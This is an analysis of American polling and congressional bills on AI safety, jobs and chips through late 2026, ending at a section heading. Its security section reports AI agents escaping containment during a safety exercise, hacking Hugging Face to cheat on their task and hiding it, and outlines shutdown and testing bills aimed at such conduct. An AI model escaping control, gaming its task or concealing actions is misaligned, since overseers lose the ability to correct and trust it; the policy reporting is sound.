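Republican and Democratic voters agreed on AI before the current alarm. In August 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, commissioned a YouGov survey in which majorities of both parties were worried about AI and wanted federal rules. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 56 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent did not.

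That agreement faced a test in September 2026, when staff and executives at AI companies warned publicly that the technology could escape control and Trump dismissed the alarm. If Republican voters had followed him, they would probably have become less worried about AI and less interested in regulating it, and the gap between the parties would probably have grown.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI regulation hardly changed between the Annenberg survey in late winter and the CNN poll in September, going from 24 points to 22. The share saying the government had done too little rose from 77 to 85 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 63 percent among Republicans. The gap on whether AI is moving too quickly widened from 5 points to 22 between YouGov's poll around June 1 and AP-NORC's in late September. The share saying "too quickly" rose from 71 to 76 percent among Democrats and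 fell from 66 to 54 percent among Republicans.

Both comparisons are imperfect because the pollsters used different wording and sampling. YouGov's small gap may also have been unusual, since Fox News had already found in January that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast. The safest reading is that Republicans did not turn against regulation in September, though they may have become more relaxed about the pace of development.

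Trump's ratings on AI are low but show no clear trend. *Trump and AI* found that 19 percent of likely voters approved of his handling of AI policy in mid-September and 52 percent disapproved. Two weeks later, AP-NORC found 31 percent approving and 67 percent disapproving. In November, Reuters and Ipsos found 26 percent of registered voters approving and 56 percent disapproving, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the first poll, 29 percent answered "not sure", which probably accounts for much of the difference.

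### Party cues

Most people have little time to study policy, so many adopt the position of a leader or party they trust. Political scientists call this taking a party cue. Voters can do this only if they know where the leader stands and trust the leader on that subject. When both conditions hold, opinion can change quickly without any new argument about the policy.

Experiments show that party cues can strongly affect people's policy views. In *Party Over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed students either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Without any mention of party, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the plan, they sided with their own party regardless of what the plan contained. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told some respondents that Trump supported the liberal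 side of an issue and others that he supported the conservative side. Many Republicans shifted toward whichever position they were told he held, especially those who knew little about politics or identified strongly with the party.

Those experiments covered policies other than AI. A similar experiment on AI would tell a random half of the Republicans surveyed what Trump thinks about AI rules, then compare their answers with those of the other half. The September 2026 polls have no such comparison group, but they show how far the two conditions were met.

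Many Republicans did not know Trump's position. In the poll *Trump and AI*, 42 percent of Republicans said he put innovation first in AI, 28 percent said safety and 30 percent were not sure. Others knew his position and disagreed. Seventy-three percent of Republicans put safety first themselves, so at least 15 percent (73 + 42 − 100) must have chosen safety while believing that Trump favored innovation. The poll also suggests that Republicans trusted him less on AI than in general, since 77 percent approved of his performance as president but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. Most of the rest were undecided about that policy, and a cue could still move them.

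Voters do not trust either party much on this subject. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten of each trusted neither. Which party leads depends on the poll:

- A New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small edge, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
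- A week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.
- Democrats led by 42 percent to 29 among registered voters in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).
- AP-NORC found 23 percent trusting Democrats more, 21 percent trusting Republicans more and 39 percent trusting neither.

The polls' answer choices explain part of this spread. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when a respondent volunteered it, and 13 percent did. AP-NORC found three times as many people who trusted neither party. Voters have so little loyalty to either party on AI that party cues influence them less than they would on taxes or abortion. That could change once one party's leaders take a position that most of their voters have heard about.

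### Support and salience

Support is the share of people who favor a policy in a poll. Salience is how much the issue matters to them when they decide how to vote. A politician can safely ignore a policy with 80 percent support if almost nobody bases their vote on it, but may have to give in to a small minority that votes on that issue alone.

Navigator Research asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7 percent included AI. That rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the largest increase of any issue on the list. AI was then level with crime and taxes, but well behind inflation at 61 percent, jobs and the economy at 44 percent and health care at 41 percent. Since respondents picked five issues each, fewer than 21 percent would have put AI first, probably far fewer.

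AI seems far more important in polls that don't make respondents weigh it against other issues. Nearly two-thirds of registered voters told CNN that AI and data centers would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Quinnipiac found that 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Respondents to polls like these can call any number of issues important. Navigator's method is closer to the choice a voter faces, because picking AI means leaving another issue out.

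Commenting on the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, acknowledged that AI was not most Americans' top issue and said it should not be.

Members of Congress who oppose AI rules have therefore run little risk so far, even though most of their voters disagree with them. The risk grew during 2026. If AI's share had kept rising by about five points a month, as it did from August to October, it would have caught up with health care early in 2027. But concern that follows alarming news often fades when the news does.

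### What happens when a question names a cost

Voters want AI to be safe and also want the United States to lead in it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China is important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the same poll, 30 percent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. At least 46 percent therefore wanted both a lead over China and a pause or slowdown (69 + 77 − 100). Some may see no conflict, perhaps because they expect China to slow down too. Others may not have thought about which they would give up.

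In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters favored careful development of AI to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. Republicans, men and voters over 65 were more likely than others to prefer rapid progress, but a majority of every group favored careful development.

In September 2026, Politico's pollsters asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind in order to reduce the risk that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent saw a real possibility of such destruction, but respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable. Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. In the Fox poll, people could choose caution without accepting that America might fall behind. The consensus largely disappeared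 when Politico's question included that risk.

In the AP-NORC results, too, Democrats and Republicans differed little over human control of AI and protection for workers. Republicans were more likely to rate economic growth and competition with other countries as highly important, and Democrats gave more weight to the environment. Opponents of an AI regulation bill can therefore appeal to Republican voters by talking about China, without having to argue that AI is safe.

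Costs to households change answers even more. In a Politico poll, 37 percent of people said they would support a new data center in their area, but support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12 percent if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. The question was about building AI infrastructure, not regulating AI. But the $5 increase alone cut support by more than a third, and support for safety rules might also drop if voters expected them to raise prices or cut jobs. Most of the 86 percent who agreed to slower development in Quinnipiac's poll would not notice the slowdown.

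### Limits of the polls

Americans disagree about who should regulate AI, and poll results vary with the options offered. Navigator Research let respondents pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent AI companies. When Fox News asked who should oversee the technology, 28 percent named the industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center offered only two options, and 52 percent wanted the federal government to lead rather than the states.

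Party figures are also less precise than national ones. The Annenberg survey included 519 Republicans and 115 independents, which implies margins of error of at least 4 and 9 points. This imprecision helps explain why independents supported regulation much more than Republicans did in that survey but slightly less in Navigator's. Rutgers recruited its respondents from an online panel that is not a random sample of the population, so its results have no conventional margin of error.

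Sponsors also influence what polls show, because they choose the questions and decide which results to publish. Demand Progress and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute campaign on the issues they polled, and Navigator Research works to help Democrats. But Fox News, whose audience leans Republican, also found large majorities in favor of caution, so sponsor bias cannot explain the overall pattern.

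Many respondents also know little about the technology. In the Rutgers survey, 59 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when respondents judged whether 12 statements about it were accurate, the average score was 48 percent, no better than guessing. Daily users were much more confident but scored 49 percent. Opinions based on so little knowledge, even sincere ones, can change quickly once campaigns and party leaders start arguing about a particular bill.

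## Security and loss-of-control risks

From July 2026, members of Congress had a specific incident to argue about. During an OpenAI safety exercise, more than a thousand of the company's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems.

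Specialists use the term "loss of control" for cases in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and may evade their attempts to stop it. A separate worry is that a system will follow the instructions of a terrorist or a hostile government. Members of both parties fear both outcomes and have written several bills together to address them, but none has become law.

### Four routes to the same worry

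Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, came to AI regulation through national security. In a floor speech on July 21, he presented a legislative agenda meant to keep the United States in the lead in AI (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). He argued in an interview that the country could make AI safer without losing the race to China (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, also starts from security. In September, he and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had shown they could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) first reported the letter.

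Some social conservatives think certain decisions belong to human beings and object to machines taking them over. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said of his bill on AI shutdowns, "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build." Many Christians use "stewardship" for the care of what God has entrusted to people, but the sentence can also be read as ordinary caution. Religious belief is harder to trace in this legislation than the other motives, because neither Moran's bill nor Hawley's mentions it.

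Progressives more often start by criticizing the companies. Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, said that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. In its release, his office also listed promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused all three of taking no meaningful steps to keep them. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck."

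Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, talks mostly about what happens when an AI system malfunctions. He wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

The motives overlap, and any of these members might cite different ones on different days. But a member who fears China, one who distrusts executives and one who fears AI itself will want different laws.

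### A federal testing program

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) in September 2025, ten months before the OpenAI incident. The bill would require developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join an Energy Department testing program. On request, they would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer that refused could not release its system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

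The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons, so it has experience with classified work. It would have 90 days to set up the program. Testers would attack each system as a sophisticated adversary would, collect data on how likely it was to escape control, deceive its operators or be used as a weapon by an enemy, and then give the developer a formal report. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing and proposals for monitoring computing hardware. The secretary would also draft options for preventing or managing superintelligence, which could include nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

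The bill is less strict than its penalties make it look, because a company that takes part in the tests may release its model whatever the results. It could submit a model, receive a report describing serious danger, and lawfully release the model the next day. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the program to supply evidence for later rules, so Congress would have to pass a second law before anyone in government could stop a model that failed.

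The bill's definition of an adverse incident covers loss of control and deception, and also "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This gives a senator who cares mainly about layoffs or monopolies a reason to support a safety bill. But critics can point out that weapons laboratories have no special knowledge of labor markets.

### Power to order a shutdown

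Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems, if developing those systems took computing power worth more than $100 million. It would work as follows:

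1. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security writes rules requiring these companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running, and shut it down entirely.
2. A company that learns of a covered incident reports it within 15 days. Covered incidents include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from a monitor, pursuing an unintended goal, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage.
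3. If the homeland security secretary determines that such an incident has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.
4. The company obeys, preserves the model's weights and records, and warns users. Officials then verify that it has complied.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

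Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first find that an incident has happened. A model that looks dangerous in a laboratory would not be enough. But some of the listed incidents, such as concealment from a monitor, may harm nobody, so the secretary could sometimes act before anyone is hurt.

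It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the incident that preceded it. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise, so OpenAI could claim the exemption. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill also seems to exclude models that a company uses only internally, since it applies to technology that companies offer to outsiders. The department could change that by rule, because the bill lets it revise both key definitions every year.

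### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on September 3 and released it on September 23. The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Hawley and Blumenthal's S.2938 defines superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that combines human-level ability in most domains, long periods of autonomous work, and the potential to modify itself in ways that escape control.

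The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get the department's approval before deploying it. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which usually means dissolution.

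According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI." Reason concluded that the bill would outlaw systems already in use at the frontier laboratories. It also objected that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

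The magazine's reading of the text seems correct. Sanders could accept that reading, since he wants the laboratories to stop. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill's reach would depend on how the new department and the courts interpret the list of traits.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team. Some safety advocates were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

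By November, Casar was also promoting a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win Republican support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because researchers were using AI in their own work. Sanders still wanted broader limits, and in a Senate speech in early December he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

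### Early access for government testers

Warner has sponsored two bills on testing. The first, S.5061, would require providers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Trump had already created a voluntary version by executive order in June, which asks companies for access up to 30 days before a wider release but lets them decline.

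Warner also distrusts how the administration runs its framework. In August he joined four other Senate Democrats in a letter that called its oversight of new models unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Hawley was more favorable, telling Roll Call that he was glad of the same informal testing and wanted "a little more process around it".

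Warner's second bill, written with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. Warner introduced it on September 24 and said the same day that he would ask the Senate to pass it at once by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block by objecting. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he told reporters (Belmore 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

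| Bill | Lead sponsors | When government steps in | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Before release, to test | Energy Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | After an incident, to limit or shut down a model | Homeland Security |
| S.5061 | Warner (D) | At least 21 days before release, to examine a model | National Security Agency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Before development, to approve or forbid | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |

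### Chip export controls

Members who disagree about regulating American developers can still agree on keeping advanced chips from China. In April 2026, senators of both parties introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the Banking Committee. Its full name refers to overseeing exports and restricting "weaponizable advanced technology" for high-risk buyers. Sanders and Casar also list export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad, so support ranges from the left of the Democratic caucus to Republicans who want to win the race with China.

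The executive branch has acted faster than Congress. Since November 19, 2026, a federal rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting time abroad on chips they could not import. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

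In early December, lawmakers were considering adding stricter AI chip export controls to the annual defense bill and wanted Trump's approval first, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). Including the controls in that bill would avoid the wait for a separate floor vote, but the bill would still need the president's signature.

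Chip controls are easier to agree on partly because they require little of American AI developers. They restrict Chinese customers and the companies that would have sold to them. Controls can slow a rival, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping. They might help the other bills indirectly, since a larger lead over China would make a few weeks of testing in the US less risky.

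### September 2026

In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Other current and former employees of the two companies also publicly expressed fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

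For about a week, a law looked possible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators of both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and to let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Lieu and Moran promoted their kill switch proposal again, and Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on S.2938.

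Republican leaders pushed back. On September 13 Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day Trump wrote on social media that talk of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He said China would do nothing to hold AI back, and complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

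Trump's question about industry leaders has two possible answers, and both can be true of the same executive. One is Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which large firms sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller competitors more. The simpler answer is that each company fears the technology but does not want to slow down alone.

On September 15 Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could slow down by themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, but he argued that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, disagreed with Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax". Like Johnson, though, he wanted industry to act first. He called for "a kind of Manhattan Project" in which industry would work out how to regulate itself, after which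 Congress might write some of the results into law. Several senators told Roll Call that Senate Republicans did not discuss AI in depth at their policy lunch that day.

A week later Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because the word artificial "makes it sound fake." He summed up the race with China as "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The next day, during a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, Sanders released his bill to ban superintelligence. He also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

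On September 29, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said his talks with Amy Klobuchar had not produced an agreement and that the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he said, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his testing bill, and Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, citing Warner's office. Cruz's objection alone blocked the request, without a recorded vote.

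Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six AI companies at the White House. It commits them to four layers of controls on frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and "almost like a constitution". He also called it "a form of protection", according to a Guardian report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's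 *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

The accord is hard to reconcile with Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax, since a president who thought it wholly imaginary would have little reason to ask for audits and board oversight. He may accept that AI can do damage and reject only the talk of extinction, or he may have wanted a response to the alarm that did not require Congress. Either way, he conceded that companies should have safety controls but refused to make them compulsory.

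### How the positions fit party doctrine

Johnson's and Trump's positions follow from the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to slash regulation. Hawley and Moran can point to the same platform's pledge on cybersecurity, although its drafters probably had foreign hackers in mind, not American software. Even on a generous reading, Hawley's bill, S.2938, goes far beyond that pledge, since it would make private companies hand over their code or pay at least $1 million a day. The 2024 Democratic platform did not promise compulsory tests, so on this point Hawley is further from a light-touch approach than the Democrats were.

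Warner, Blumenthal and Lieu are closer to their party's position. Democrats had promised to fund government work on dangerous capabilities, and these members would give that work legal force. Sanders and Casar depart from the party's platform, which did not mention pausing or banning AI and praised the technology's "extraordinary potential".

A vote on compulsory testing would probably split Republicans while most Democrats voted yes, roughly as happened in the California Assembly on SB 53. A vote on the Sanders-Casar ban would probably split Democrats while nearly all Republicans voted no. These predictions are guesses based on speeches and sponsorships, since none of the federal bills has had a roll-call vote. If they are right, AI safety divides both parties, though each of these bills would divide only one.

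### The case for a light touch

Opponents of these bills have better arguments than "hoax". Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, said in a 2026 statement responding to the Sanders-Casar announcement that a ban would delay medical breakthroughs, scientific research, productivity gains and lower costs for families. If AI speeds up the discovery of a drug, a pause means that some patients die waiting for it, and nobody will be able to identify them. Politicians have reason to give more weight to the victims of an AI disaster, who would be visible.

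Even if a pause made American AI safer, it could let a Chinese laboratory reach superintelligence first. The world would still face whatever danger superintelligence brings, and Americans would have lost their influence over how its builders handled it. A shutdown order would also be limited, since Homeland Security cannot turn off a Chinese model that users have downloaded and run on their own machines. On this view, a domestic ban without an enforceable treaty does some harm and may not remove the risk. Sanders and Casar do call for international agreements, but their pause would begin before any exist.

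Legislation can also get the details wrong. S.2938 defines an advanced system by the computing power used to train it, and Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to approve any better definition the energy secretary proposed. The superintelligence ban depends on traits that "could lead to" something nobody has yet built. Company engineers know their own systems best and can change a safeguard in an afternoon. Companies also already have legal reasons to be careful, because breaking into another firm's computers is illegal whether a person or an AI agent does it.

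These arguments are strong against a pause but much weaker against testing. Giving the National Security Agency 21 days of access would help China little, since Trump's own framework already asks for up to 30. A testing program that cannot block a release could hardly delay a medicine for long. Self-regulation also has a poor recent record, as OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped. Johnson says companies should slow down if they want to, but each laboratory fears that the others will overtake it, which is a standard reason for a rule that binds them all. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were among those calling for greater government oversight, according to Cappelletti.

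The September 29 accord is the light-touch side's best evidence that its approach can work. Companies signed it within weeks of the staff warnings, while the Senate could not agree on a bill to introduce. But the accord is only morally binding, so a company that ignores it faces no fine. Its value will depend on whether the auditors publish their findings and whether a company ever delays a model because of an audit.

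### Why agreement on the danger has not produced a remedy

The case for each remedy depends on how things are expected to go wrong. Testing before release helps if the danger is customers misusing a finished product. It helps much less if a system can escape while its developers are still working on it, as OpenAI's agents did. A shutdown power helps if officials notice the problem in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere. People who doubt both conditions support a pause or a ban, because they think government must act before the system exists. Someone can therefore share Sanders's fear of superintelligence and still reject his bill, or think Warner's bill useless because it comes too late.

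Members also disagree about who should oversee AI. Lori Trahan defended giving the job to the Commerce Department in the draft she wrote with Jay Obernolte because she wanted officials to work where the public could follow, not inside the security agencies, Roll Call reported. S.2938 would put much of the work in classified tests, and Warner's first bill would give it to an intelligence agency. Security-minded members have a reason for secrecy, since a published account of how a model helps design a weapon could help someone build one. Members who distrust the companies want the results published so that voters and courts can use them.

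Partisan distrust makes this worse. Democrats who vote for the kill switch would let a Trump appointee order a company's product offline before any court has reviewed the order, while Republicans would have to accept that whoever wins in 2028 will have the same power. Some Democrats already call the administration's handling of new models haphazard, so they would want strict conditions on the power, as would companies. But each condition takes time to satisfy, and an emergency power is useful only if officials can use it quickly.

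Agreement is also harder to reach once a bill has to pass. The Senate negotiators tied their safety requirements to an override of state laws, which many Democrats oppose. Similarly, most voters want caution, but they were split in a Politico poll when the question mentioned the possibility of falling behind. Opponents of a bill can appeal to that concern without denying that AI is dangerous.

Casar's narrower bill may be the best test of whether the two parties can agree. Hawley's bill, S.2938, would already have the Energy Department report on "automated AI development capabilities", which is close to what Casar wants to restrict. The department's testers could measure these capabilities, and Congress could set a limit on them. But automated research is also how a country would quickly build a lead in AI, so the objection about China applies especially strongly to this proposal. Republicans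 who support testing may still oppose a limit.

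## Job losses and the local costs of data centers

Hawley and Warner sponsor separate bills on AI safety, but they wrote their bill on AI and jobs together. They announced it in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A senator can support it without believing that AI will ever escape human control. Voters in both parties also worry about jobs.

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, have caused a more local dispute over electricity costs, water and land. Members of both parties have sponsored bills on jobs and on data centers, but none of the main ones became law before the November 2026 election.

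### Why jobs unite the left and the populist right

In May 2025 Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts a populist talk show, told Axios that few people were considering how AI would eviscerate entry-level office and technology jobs for people under 30. When Sen. Bernie Sanders published a report on AI and work that October, he accused a handful of billionaires of "moving as fast as they can to replace human workers", according to his office. He also made his case in a Fox News op-ed that day. A month later Hawley said that AI "is already replacing American workers."

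All three blame American employers. The 2024 Republican platform blamed workers' troubles on causes abroad, so Hawley and Bannon are keeping their party's promise to defend workers but naming a different threat. Democrats allied with unions had less to change, because their platform already called for workers to have a voice in how employers use AI.

Hawley and Sanders's staff also rely on what appears to be the same forecast. In the article that quoted Bannon, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The staff report cites him by name, while Hawley attributed the same unemployment figures to "experts". Amodei knows what his company's models can do, but the forecast also depends on how fast employers adopt them. He also has a commercial interest in employers believing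 that the models can do a junior employee's work.

Members closer to business usually prefer to help workers adapt. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, chairs the labor committee, on which Sanders is the ranking member. At an October 2025 hearing, Cassidy said Americans should be "trained with tools to stay competitive", according to the CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives. Training places no duty on the companies that adopt AI. The Trump administration treats AI as key to American competitiveness, according to Axios in *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025).

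The economic argument for this position is that automation also creates work. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff that the company would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. If so, a rule that makes it costly to cut the old jobs could delay the new ones. But Jassy also expected Amazon's total corporate workforce to shrink over the next few years, so the company's example is not reassuring.

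### A bill to count the jobs

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on how AI had affected their workforce. The department would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), a release from Warner's office. TechRadar reported in *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced* that the requirement would apply to publicly traded companies and certain private ones. The reports would cover layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI, hiring prompted by AI, and retraining, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

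"Good policy starts with good data," Warner said. The bill is an easy vote for Democrats, although it gives workers no say in what their employers do. It is harder for Republicans who promised to slash regulations, because it requires private firms to file new federal paperwork. Hawley can answer that the bill forbids nothing, so an employer who reports 5,000 layoffs may still carry them out.

It is difficult to decide which job losses are "due to AI". Suppose a bank gives its call center staff a chatbot, handles more calls than before and does not replace the 200 people who leave that year. The bank could attribute the 200 missing jobs to AI, ordinary turnover or weak demand, and an inspector would struggle to prove it wrong. An executive may also overstate AI's role to persuade investors that it is saving money, or understate it to avoid a headline about machines replacing staff.

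In March 2026, a group of senators instead asked for questions about AI to be added to existing federal surveys, including the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate and the survey of employers' job openings (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Employers would report how many of their hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to their use of AI. The same attribution problem would remain, but the surveys already sample employers of all sizes, while the bill would mainly cover large ones.

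### How Sanders's staff reached 97 million jobs

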